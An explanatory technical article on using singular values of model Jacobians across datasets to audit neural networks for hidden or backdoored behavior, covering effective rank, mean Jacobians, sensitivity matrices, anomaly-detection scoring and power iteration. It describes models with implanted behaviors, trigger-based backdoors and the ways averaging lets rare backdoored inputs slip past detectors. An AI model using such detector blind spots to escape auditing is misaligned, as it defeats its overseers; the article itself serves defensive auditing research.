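# Spectral analysis of model Jacobians across whole datasets for behavioral auditing

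## Jacobians, singular values and behavioral audits

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its first derivatives. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, and the entries of its Jacobian give the rate at which each output number changes with each input number. Spectral analysis describes a matrix by a few characteristic numbers. The most important here are the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors that point in different directions.

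A behavioral audit searches a model for behavior that its developers did not intend or that somebody planted. Auditors do much of this work by prompting the model and reading its answers. A spectral audit would instead compute the singular values of the model's Jacobian at every input in a large dataset and look for inputs, or whole models, with unusual values. Experiments are needed to determine whether unusual singular values accompany unusual behavior.

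### The Jacobian of a network

A network f maps an input x, a list of n numbers, to an output f(x), a list of m numbers. In an image classifier, x holds the pixel values and f(x) holds one score per class. The Jacobian J at x is the m × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. Amjad, Lyu and Rodrigues (2020), in *Model-Aware Regularization for Deep Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, write out this matrix for networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. A small change δ to the input changes the output by approximately Jδ.

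The approximation holds only near x. A network's derivatives vary with the input, so each input has its own Jacobian. A purely linear network would have the same Jacobian everywhere, leaving nothing to compare across a dataset. Some authors also use "Jacobian" for derivatives with respect to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Here the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

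Language models need one more step, because words can't be varied by small amounts. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of d numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer of the model then takes in the residual stream and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each possible next token. The residual stream can vary continuously, so one can differentiate with respect to it at any depth.

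A layer-to-layer Jacobian describes how the residual stream at a later layer responds to a small change at an earlier one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), the response of the final residual stream at position t′ to a small change at layer ℓ and position t. There is one such d-by-d matrix for every pair of positions with t′ at or after t, since these models work from left to right and a change at one token has no effect on earlier tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, take one layer at a time, ∂h(ℓ+1)/∂h(ℓ). By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the Jacobians of its layers.

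*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts, because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendencies with how it uses a concept in that one text. An auditor looking for an odd input wants the prompt-specific part, which averaging removes.

### Singular values in a two-by-two case

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and its Jacobian at some input is

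J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]],

with first row (3, 0) and second row (4, 5). Multiply J by every vector of length 1 and the unit circle becomes an ellipse. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes.

The singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Here JᵀJ is [[25, 20], [20, 25]]. An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. JᵀJ maps (1, 1) to (45, 45) and (1, −1) to (5, −5), so its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, and the singular values of J are 6.71 and 2.24. If both inputs rise by the same small amount, the output moves 6.71 times as far as the input did. If one rises and the other falls by that amount, the output moves 2.24 times as far. The input and output directions that correspond to each singular value are called singular vectors.

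The eigenvalues of J are 3 and 5, because J sends (1, −2) to (3, −6) and (0, 1) to (0, 5). Eigenvalues describe only the vectors that a matrix maps to multiples of themselves, and they exist only for square matrices. A Jacobian from a thousand pixels to ten class scores is not square. An auditor usually wants to know how much a small change in the input can change the output. For J, the largest amplification factor is 6.71, well above both eigenvalues.

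Deleting the 4 makes the difference plain. It leaves the eigenvalues alone and changes everything else.

| Quantity | J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] | With the 4 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Singular values | 6.71 and 2.24 | 5 and 3 |
| Sum of squared singular values | 50 | 34 |
| Frobenius norm | 7.07 | 5.83 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Effective rank, plain singular values | 1.75 | 1.94 |
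| Effective rank, squared singular values | 1.38 | 1.78 |
| Spectral density of JᵀJ | half at 45, half at 5 | half at 25, half at 9 |

### What the common summaries measure

A model's Jacobian may have thousands of singular values for each input, too many to compare by eye across a dataset. Researchers therefore reduce them to a spectral summary, and the choice of summary determines which kinds of anomalies they can detect.

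The largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, is the greatest factor by which any small change can grow. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries, which for J is 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50. The Frobenius norm better reflects the typical case: for a random direction of length 1, the squared stretch averages 50/2 = 25, so a typical small change grows about fivefold, compared with 6.71-fold in the worst case. Doubling every entry of J doubles both norms.

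Stable rank and effective rank describe the shape of the spectrum, and doubling J changes neither. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, here 50/45 = 1.11. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) states that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. The ordinary rank of J is 2, and it would still be 2 if the smaller singular value were a billionth. Unlike the ordinary rank, the stable rank varies continuously with the matrix, so a small perturbation leaves it essentially unchanged. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) gives this as the reason for the name.

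Effective rank has a similar purpose but uses all the singular values. Each singular value is divided by their sum to give a share p, and the effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the shares, −Σ p log p. For J, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75. It would be 2 if the singular values were equal, and it falls toward 1 as one of them dominates. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses this version, which comes from Roy and Vetterli. Fernando and Guitchounts square the singular values before taking shares, which changes the shares to 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank to 1.38. Two papers can therefore report different effective ranks for the same matrix, so a reader has to check the formulas before comparing values.

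Spectral density is the distribution of a matrix's eigenvalues, each with equal weight. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squared singular values of J. If they are 5 and 45, half of the density is at each value. For a large matrix, the density is effectively a histogram. Because the eigenvalues are weighted equally, a single very large singular value among 4,096 makes up only 1/4,096 of the histogram, so the Jacobian at an input can have an ordinary spectral density even if its largest singular value is unusually large.

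The product of all a model's layer Jacobians can have a much lower effective rank than a single layer's Jacobian. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact layer Jacobians for three language models on 1,000 samples of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436, while the product of all the layers had an effective rank of 6.7, so small changes at the bottom of the network reach the top in only about seven directions. Training produces most of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 at random initialization to about 42 at the end of training.

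The same researchers also performed the large-scale equivalent of deleting the 4. They rewrote each layer's Jacobian in a triangular form with the eigenvalues on the diagonal, removed everything off the diagonal, and multiplied the layers together again. Each layer kept its eigenvalues, but the effective rank of Llama's full product rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so eigenvalues alone would have been a poor guide to the narrowing.

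Singular values also omit the rotation that complex eigenvalues describe. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians in these models come in complex pairs, and each pair represents a rotation combined with some stretching or shrinking. A quarter turn of the plane, [[0, −1], [1, 0]], has singular values 1 and 1, and so does the identity matrix, so an audit based only on singular values would give them the same score. The singular vectors would distinguish them, but most short summaries leave the vectors out.

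### Products in place of the matrix

The layer-to-layer Jacobian for a whole text is much larger than the blocks in these experiments. For T tokens of width d, the residual stream at one layer has Td numbers, so the matrix from one layer to another has (Td)² entries. With 1,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the matrix for one input has about 17 trillion entries, which take up 34 terabytes at two bytes each. Nearly half the entries are zero because tokens cannot affect earlier ones, but the rest still take up about 17 terabytes.

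Spectral analysis is still conceivable because software can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without constructing the Jacobian. *Gradients of Functions of Large Matrices* (Krämer, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the essence of automatic differentiation, the technique that also computes the gradients for training. By the chain rule, the Jacobian J of a model with L successive layers is the product J_L ⋯ J₂J₁, so the software can compute Jv by multiplying v by J₁, the result by J₂, and so on. At each step, it holds one vector and applies the layer's derivative using a rule for that layer's operations.

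Going through the layers from input to output gives the Jacobian-vector product Jv, which describes how the output changes when the input moves slightly in a chosen direction v. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation, this takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function once. For an operation such as sin(x), the computer spends one unit of work on sin(x), one on its derivative cos(x), and one on multiplying cos(x) by the incoming change. If the input stays fixed, each additional v takes about as much computation as one more evaluation, because the first two steps don't need to be repeated.

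Going through the layers backward gives the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu, which shows which input changes push the output in a chosen direction u. This is the backward pass of ordinary training, and it also takes about as much compute as three evaluations. It needs intermediate results from every layer, so its memory use grows with depth, while the forward product can discard them as it goes.

In the small example, J times (1, 0) is (3, 4), the first column of J, and Jᵀ times (1, 0) is (3, 0), the first row of J. Each product therefore recovers one column or one row. Recovering the whole matrix for the 1,000-token text would take about 4.1 million products, which is too many even for one input, let alone a dataset.

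A matrix-free method uses only a modest number of such products. Amjad and colleagues, for instance, start from a random vector and alternate the two kinds of product to estimate the largest singular value. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, list Jacobians in machine learning among the standard uses of these methods and explain why the starting vectors, or probe vectors, should be random. Any fixed set of probes will miss the important directions of some matrix. An auditor who always probed J with (1, −1) would measure a stretch of 2.24 and never find the stretch of 6.71. Random probes make such a miss unlikely, though the estimates are often accurate to only a few digits.

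### What an auditor has, and the two tasks

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. Developers do this routinely. Anthropic ran what it calls an automated behavioral audit on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model tried to provoke revealing behavior, drawing on a list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scored the transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic notes that simulated scenarios differ from real use, most sessions are in English, and very long tasks get little coverage.

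An audit that only sends text and reads replies is black-box. A spectral audit is white-box, because computing Jacobian products requires the model's weights. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee better results. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had an AI investigator try to name the behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, in which a helper model generated many varied text openings for the target to continue. White-box tools helped on some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. None of the tools used a Jacobian's singular values, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a spectral audit would work, but its results provide a baseline for comparison.

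Auditing can refer to two tasks, one of which is identifying what is wrong with a whole model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, addresses a narrower version of this task, which is to predict whether a trained model contains a backdoor, often without access to its training data. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because the auditor is judging models, a useful reference set consists of other models. The program's statistical tests on weights worked best on small models for which such sets existed, and lost much of their power on large ones.

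The other task is to flag individual inputs on which a model already in use did not produce its output in the normal way. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of a classifier that labels two pictures "airplane" through different mechanisms, one because it shows an airplane and the other because it contains a checkerboard pattern that an attacker chose as a trigger. They assume the defender has the trained weights and a small trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, but does not know how training went. They test on backdoors because a planted trigger gives a known anomaly to look for, whereas nobody can reliably produce a model that has become deceptive by itself.

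One attraction of flagging is that a monitor could detect a model acting for abnormal reasons even when nobody can describe those reasons, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. The paper adds that one must be confident about what counts as an individual mechanism. This condition matters for spectral scores because a singular value is a property of the whole map at one input and does not divide that map into mechanisms.

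*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies models that answer differently depending on whether the prompt contains the name Alice or Bob. To flag unusual examples, the researchers turned each example into a short vector of measurements, fitted a Gaussian to the vectors from easy Alice examples only, and scored new examples by their distance from its center, scaled by the spread in each direction. They then checked whether hard Bob examples scored higher than hard Alice examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses the same method with other measurements, including the activations of internal layers. An auditor could instead use the largest singular value and stable rank of the model's Jacobian as the measurements, without changing the rest of the method.

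### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three anomalous inputs have largest singular values of 9, 7 and 4, and four normal inputs have 8, 5, 3 and 2. The 9 exceeds all four normal values, the 7 exceeds three and the 4 exceeds two, so the anomalous value is higher in 9 of the 12 possible pairs and the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several kinds of language-model backdoor, with a method that relies on small changes to the weights and does not use the input Jacobian.

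To act on a score, an auditor has to pick a threshold and flag the inputs that score above it. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that get flagged. With a threshold of 6 in the example, the detector catches two of the three anomalies and flags one normal input in four, a false positive rate of 25%.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and doesn't account for how rare anomalies are, which matters a great deal at the scale of a dataset. If 100 of a million inputs are anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate flags 90 anomalous inputs and 9,999 normal ones, and someone has to review all 10,089.

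## Ways to combine many Jacobians into one summary

A dataset of N inputs gives N Jacobians, J₁ to J_N. An auditor can compute singular values for each one separately, or combine the Jacobians into a single matrix and analyze that. A behavior that stands out in one summary can be missing from another, because the singular values of the average Jacobian generally differ from the average of the individual Jacobians' singular values.

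### Four summaries and how they relate

The simplest summary lists the singular values of each input's Jacobian separately, so an auditor can trace an unusual value to the input that produced it. But the list leaves out the singular vectors, so it doesn't show whether the model responds to the same direction at two inputs with the same singular values.

The mean Jacobian is the entry-by-entry average, J̄ = (J₁ + … + J_N)/N. If someone makes the same small change δ at every input, J̄δ is the average change in the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses this property to steer language models. The method adds the same vector to the residual stream in many contexts, and the mean Jacobian gives the expected first-order shift in each word's score if the scaling step before the output stays fixed.

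The sensitivity matrix M = (J₁ᵀJ₁ + … + J_NᵀJ_N)/N is computed by squaring each Jacobian, as JᵢᵀJᵢ, and then averaging the results. For a small input change δ, δᵀMδ is the average squared length of the resulting output change. A Jacobian's gain in a given direction is the factor by which it stretches vectors in that direction. Each eigenvalue of M is the mean squared gain in the input direction given by its eigenvector.

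To form the stacked Jacobian S, write J₁ above J₂ above J₃ and so on, which gives a matrix with Nm rows and n columns. The squared length of Sv is the sum of the squared lengths of J₁v, J₂v and the rest, so

SᵀS = J₁ᵀJ₁ + … + J_NᵀJ_N = N·M.

If M has eigenvalues λᵢ, then SᵀS has eigenvalues Nλᵢ and S has singular values √(Nλᵢ). The right singular vectors of S are the eigenvectors of M, so M and S contain the same information about input directions on different scales.

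For a million Jacobians of 4,096 × 4,096 entries, the stack S would take up 67 terabytes at four bytes per entry, while M takes up 67 megabytes. But S doesn't need to be stored, because multiplying it by a vector takes one Jacobian-vector product per input, and multiplying Sᵀ by a vector takes one vector-Jacobian product per input. Any matrix-free method that works on a single Jacobian therefore also works on the stack for a dataset of N inputs, with N times as much computation per product.

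The mean Jacobian and the sensitivity matrix are linked by the identity that splits a mean square into a squared mean and a variance:

M = J̄ᵀJ̄ + the average of (Jᵢ − J̄)ᵀ(Jᵢ − J̄).

In any direction, the gain of the mean Jacobian is therefore at most the root-mean-square gain of the individual Jacobians. The two are equal only if the model responds to that direction in the same way at every input. The per-input list determines only the trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. This trace equals the sum of squared singular values for each input, averaged over inputs. How the total divides among the eigenvalues depends on the directions, which the list omits.

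### Cancellation, rank and rare inputs

If one input has the Jacobian J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] from the earlier example and another has −J, the mean Jacobian is the zero matrix. An auditor who looked only at the mean would conclude that the output doesn't depend on the input. The sensitivity matrix M is JᵀJ, with eigenvalues 45 and 5, because squaring removes the sign before averaging. But M would be the same if both inputs had the Jacobian J, so it cannot distinguish a model that responds consistently from one whose response reverses.

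Averaging Jacobians can hide their low rank, even if they are squared first. Suppose the Jacobian is diag(2, 0) at one input, with 2 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and diag(0, 2) at another. Each responds to a single direction, so its rank and stable rank are both 1. Their mean is diag(1, 1), whose rank and stable rank are both 2. The sensitivity matrix, which is the mean of JᵀJ, is diag(2, 2), so it also has equal singular values. An auditor would have to look at the inputs separately to learn that the model never responds to both directions at once.

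Averaging can also hide rare inputs. Suppose 9,999 inputs have a gain of 1 in some direction, one input has a gain of 30 in that direction, and the outputs all move the same way. The outlier raises the mean gain from 1 to (9,999 + 30)/10,000 = 1.0029, or about 0.3%, and the mean squared gain from 1 to (9,999 + 900)/10,000 = 1.0899, or about 9%. Either shift could easily pass for ordinary variation between models or samples. The outlier is easy to see in a list of per-input gains, where every other value is 1.

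| Example | Singular values of each input's Jacobian | Singular values of the mean Jacobian | Eigenvalues of the sensitivity matrix | Singular values of the stacked Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J and −J | 6.71 and 2.24 for both | 0 and 0 | 45 and 5 | 9.49 and 3.16 |
| diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2) | 2 and 0 for both | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Gain 1 at 9,999 inputs, 30 at one | 1 for 9,999 inputs, 30 for one | 1.0029 | 1.0899 | 104.4 |

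An outlier is slightly easier to detect if no other input responds to its direction, because M then gains a separate eigenvalue of 900/10,000 = 0.09. But a direction in which all 10,000 inputs have a gain of 0.3 gives the same eigenvalue, since 0.3² = 0.09. The auditor can't distinguish the two cases from M alone.

### What averaging does in real models

These effects matter only if a model's Jacobians vary enough from one input to the next. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, examined four open language models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer, one token ahead. They used 96 texts, which included Wikipedia articles in six languages, code, poems, contracts and recipes.

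The researchers took the logarithms of each Jacobian's 100 largest singular values and plotted them in two dimensions, choosing axes that captured as much of the variation among individual Jacobians as possible. They then added the mean Jacobian to the plot, and in all four models it landed away from the individual ones. This evidence is visual, with no measured distance, and the 768 Jacobians are not independent because each text supplied eight of them. Still, it is a reason not to treat the spectrum of a mean Jacobian as the spectrum of a typical input.

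A constructed example in the same paper shows how large the discrepancy can be. Every Jacobian has the same singular values, which shrink by a constant factor from one to the next, and the same set of directions, but the values are matched to the directions at random for each input. With three directions and the values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, every individual Jacobian has a stable rank of 1.31. As the number of inputs grows, each singular value of the mean Jacobian approaches 0.29, the average of the three values, and its stable rank approaches 3.

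Averaging can also lower the apparent rank. Suppose a model responds to one direction in the same way on every input, but to another with a random sign. Each Jacobian has rank two, but the mean tends to rank one because the responses to the second direction cancel. A low-rank mean Jacobian therefore does not prove that the model uses only a few directions on each input.

In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) found substantial cancellation of this kind inside three language models. They split each Jacobian into two parts, one acting on the directions in which activations vary near the given input and the other on all remaining directions. For each part, they divided the norm of the average by the average of the norms, a ratio they call coherence. It is 1 if all inputs agree and 0 if their responses cancel completely. In later layers, the coherence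 of the first part dropped well below that of the full Jacobian, especially in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first part did not shrink correspondingly for individual inputs. The mean Jacobian therefore loses much of the response to the changes that the model's activations undergo in ordinary use.

### The three factors behind the mean's singular values

Ostrow and colleagues also worked out which directions survive. A context is a text together with a source position in it, and the lag is the number of tokens from that position to a later one. They write K for the Jacobian that links the source position to the final layer at the later position. For any input direction v of length 1, they define three quantities.

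- Magnitude is the average length of Kv over all contexts and lags.
- Lag coherence compares two lengths. Average Kv over lags within each context, take the length of the result, and average those lengths over contexts. Then divide by the magnitude.
- Context coherence is the length of the average of Kv over everything, divided by the average length that remained after averaging over lags.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. When the three quantities are multiplied, the denominators cancel and leave the length of J̄v. The largest singular value of the mean Jacobian is the greatest such length, so

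σ₁(J̄) = the maximum over directions v of magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence.

The formula is an identity and holds for any collection of Jacobians. For example, suppose that a push along v moves a single output number by 4 at the first lag and 2 at the second in one context, and by −3 and then 1 in another. The magnitude is the average size of these movements, (4 + 2 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Averaging over lags leaves 3 and −1, whose average size is 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Averaging 3 and −1 gives 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The product 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 equals 1, which is also the plain average of 4, 2, −3 and 1, so the effect under the mean Jacobian is 1 even though the average size of the movements is 2.5.

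The formula also shows why a rare input barely affects the mean. If one context in 10,000 has a gain of 30 in some direction and the others have none, the context coherence is 1, because no other response opposes it, but the magnitude is only 30/10,000 = 0.003. Any method that looks for context-dependent behavior by searching for low coherence would miss this case.

Inconsistent responses fade more in the mean when they overlap less across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues model each context's Jacobian as a common part A plus a part R that varies by context and is on average no larger than A. If the responses of two random contexts to the same push overlap by a fraction η of their squared size, the norm of the averaged R is at most √η times the norm of A. With η = 0.01, each singular value of the mean Jacobian differs from the corresponding singular value of A by at most 10% of A's largest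 singular value.

The researchers tested whether the leading directions of a mean Jacobian from real models stay strong and consistent on new text. They computed the mean from 512 Wikipedia articles and took its top 50 right singular vectors. Then they measured the three factors on news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes, at lags from 1 to 128. In all four models, each factor fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth, and the directions were more coherent than random ones. The mathematics guarantees that the product of the factors falls on the original articles, but not that each factor falls separately or that the ordering carries over to other kinds of text.

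The mean Jacobian's directions had a smaller advantage over principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The principal components also had large magnitudes, and on Qwen3 14B they matched the mean Jacobian's directions after the fifth. The measurements cover one layer and one window of lags per model, and the articles used to compute the mean came from a single dataset.

In a synthetic task, the researchers could control each factor. Three hidden variables each move around a ring of states, and a small transformer has to predict the next observation. A variable that persists longer before resetting has a larger magnitude. A variable that moves faster has lower lag coherence, because its effect points in a new direction at each token. A key token that sometimes reverses the meaning of an observation lowers context coherence. The leading singular vectors of the mean Jacobian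 corresponded to the three variables in the predicted order. For lag coherence, this held in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other.

The results for context coherence were noisier. One variable reversed its meaning half the time, so an ideal predictor would have a context coherence of 0 for it, but the transformer's was much higher. Trained networks may therefore handle context more uniformly than the task requires, in which case averaging their Jacobians would lose less information, though one toy task is weak evidence that the same holds for large models.

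### Strong response and actual use

A large singular value means that a push in some direction would have a strong effect, but the model's activations may never move in that direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-direction example in which the mean Jacobian has a single nonzero singular value, belonging to the first direction. If activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first direction accounts for about 1% of the activation variance. If the two variances are swapped, it accounts for about 99%, although the Jacobians are unchanged. The same argument applies to the sensitivity matrix and to per-input singular values, because they don't use the distribution of activations around an input either.

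Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the mean Jacobian with the slope of a linear regression that predicts the final layer's vectors from an earlier layer's activations. The two are equal if the activations have a Gaussian distribution, by a result of the statistician Charles Stein. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

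The mean Jacobian can differ from the best-fitting linear map. For example, the derivative of f(x) = x³ is 3x², so the average derivative is 3 for any x with mean 0 and variance 1. The best-fitting line also has a slope of 3 if x is Gaussian, but its slope is 1 if x is always 1 or −1, because then x³ = x. Yan and colleagues derived a formula for this gap and measured it in Qwen3 8B, where it shrinks as the starting layer gets closer to the output. In early layers, it is therefore safer to read the mean Jacobian as an average response to small changes in activations than as a summary of how activations and outputs vary together.

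### Which token positions to include

In a language model, even a single text gives many Jacobian blocks to combine, one for each pair of source and target positions. A text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 nonzero blocks, and only 1,000 of them link a position to itself.

The blocks differ greatly in strength. Yan and colleagues define the Jacobian energy of a pair as the squared norm of its block. In Qwen3 8B, a small share of pairs holds most of the energy, and the concentration increases toward the output. Many high-energy pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbor. The others involve a few positions that either affect many later positions or respond to many earlier ones. A plain average over all pairs gives each of the many weak blocks as much weight as a strong one.

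To test whether the weak blocks matter, the researchers built mean Jacobians from only the strongest pairs. They used each one as a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, on six sets of tasks with known intermediate concepts. They then counted the combinations of layer and position at which one of the ten top-ranked words named such a concept. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the strongest 20%, and 16.5 with the strongest 1%. Using the strongest 20% did not help on every set, and the count for questions that require several factual steps fell from 16.6 to 16.4. Leaving out the blocks that link a position to itself lowered the average to 15.0. The researchers describe the work as in progress. It covers one model, and each mean is computed from 200 texts.

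Published mean Jacobians differ in these choices. Ostrow and colleagues average over lags from 1 to 128, which leaves out the blocks that link a position to itself. Murphy and Brostow include those blocks and sum over the target positions instead of averaging. For texts of that length, the singular values of the two versions would differ in scale by a factor of about a hundred. They would also differ in content, because layers only add to the residual stream, so a block that links a position to itself always contains the identity matrix. This component is the same at every input, so averaging over inputs never cancels it.

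The spectrum for a single input also depends on whether the auditor adds the Jacobian blocks for different token positions before computing singular values. Suppose a push raises an output number at one token and lowers it by the same amount at the next. If the auditor adds the two blocks first, the effect disappears. The Jacobian of the whole text has separate rows for each target position, so its singular values reflect both changes. An auditor who compares inputs therefore has to use the same positions and the same order of operations for all of them.

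### The history of squaring before averaging

The sensitivity matrix comes from engineering. In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) wanted to find the few combinations of parameters that matter in a computationally demanding simulation with a hundred parameters. Their function f has a single output, so its Jacobian is one row, the gradient. They average the outer product of the gradient with itself over the possible inputs, and they prove that each eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is the mean squared derivative along its eigenvector. For f = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), the only direction with a nonzero eigenvalue is (0.7, 0.3), so the function depends only on the single variable 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂.

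Constantine and colleagues call the space spanned by the directions with large eigenvalues the active subspace. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists "multi-index" and "multi-ridge" among the other names for functions that vary only within such a subspace. In practice, Constantine and colleagues compute the subspace from the singular value decomposition of a matrix whose columns are many sampled gradients, which is the stacked Jacobian transposed and rescaled. They warn that if a function varies only in a small part of its domain, the samples may not reveal the directions that matter. This is worse than the outlier among 10,000 inputs, because the sample may contain no outlier at all.

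Machine learning researchers call the sensitivity matrix the average gradient outer product. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed that training shapes each layer's weight matrix W so that WᵀW is proportional to this average. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices exceeded 0.85. For networks with several outputs, the paper averages JᵀJ, which gives exactly the sensitivity matrix.

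They also used the matrix for something close to an audit. They trained a network to recognize lipstick in photographs of faces, and it was right 90.8% of the time. The diagonal of the matrix, which holds the mean squared derivative for each pixel, was large around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7%, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.2%, to slightly better than chance. A single dataset-wide matrix made this unintended shortcut easy to find because the network relied on it for ordinary faces. A backdoor triggered by only a handful of inputs would contribute very little to the average.

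The proposed link to the weights can fail for a related reason. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which WᵀW and the average gradient outer product are almost uncorrelated. Nearly all the data consist of one input, (1, 1, 0, 0), and a small fraction p comes from other inputs. The trained network's coefficients are small enough to keep the norm of every input's gradient outer product at or below 100, so the average lies within 100p of the common input's matrix. This counterexample undermines the average gradient outer product as an account of training. The matrix still correctly measures average sensitivity, but that average almost entirely reflects the common input.

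*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the layers inside a network. It first drops directions in which activations hardly vary and rescales the others to equal variance, so that a large singular value means a strong response to changes of a size found in the data. It then stacks the Jacobians from one layer to the next over all data points and uses the right singular vectors as a new coordinate system. To measure how strongly the new coordinates interact, it uses a root mean square, because positive and negative effects would cancel in a simple sum.

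The researchers point out that the singular vectors of a single data point give the sparsest interactions for that point, and that the shared coordinates are a guess at the best compromise across points. The shared coordinates worked on a network trained to do modular addition and on a small image classifier, where they isolated more of the features that affect the output than principal components did. On two small language models, they were no easier to interpret than principal components, so knowing the directions to which a layer responds most strongly was not enough to explain what the layer does.

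Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, use the sensitivity matrix to predict how different two images look to a person, and they give a rare measurement of how much the matrix varies between inputs. They call their version a Jacobian lens, although it averages JᵀJ and has little in common with the language-model method of that name. In the image encoder DINOv2-S, they measure how the final output responds to changes after the first block, where each image patch has a vector of 384 numbers. The leading 64 of the 384 eigenvectors account for 76.5% of the trace. Comparing images along those 64 directions instead of along all 384 equally raised the correlation with human ratings on one standard test from 0.784 to 0.850.

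Estimating the matrix from 100 unlabeled photographs took 35 seconds. The 64 directions fitted to one image alone overlapped the shared directions by a median of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Two different methods of fitting the same image agreed with each other no better, at 0.69. For this encoder, differences between images are therefore hard to separate from the error in estimating a single image's directions. An auditor could score each input by how far its sensitive directions differ from the shared ones, but would first need a more repeatable estimate for a single input.

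## Power iteration and the Lanczos method for the largest singular values

Power iteration and the Lanczos method are the two standard algorithms for estimating the largest singular value of one input's Jacobian J. Both work on JᵀJ, whose eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the squared singular values of J. Neither has to form J or JᵀJ explicitly, because one Jacobian-vector product gives Jv and one vector-Jacobian product then turns Jv into JᵀJv. A few dozen of these pairs of products are usually enough to estimate the largest singular value to within about 1%.

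### Power iteration

Power iteration repeats that pair of products:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Jv. Its length is the current estimate of the largest singular value.
3. Compute Jᵀ(Jv), scale the result to length 1, make it the new v and go back to step 2.

The earlier example, J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], has singular values 6.71 and 2.24. We start from v = (1, 0) to keep the arithmetic simple. Jv is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the first estimate of the largest singular value is 5. Multiplying (3, 4) by Jᵀ gives (25, 20), which scales to the unit vector (0.78, 0.62), the next v. The next two estimates are 6.672 and 6.7077, and the exact value is 6.7082.

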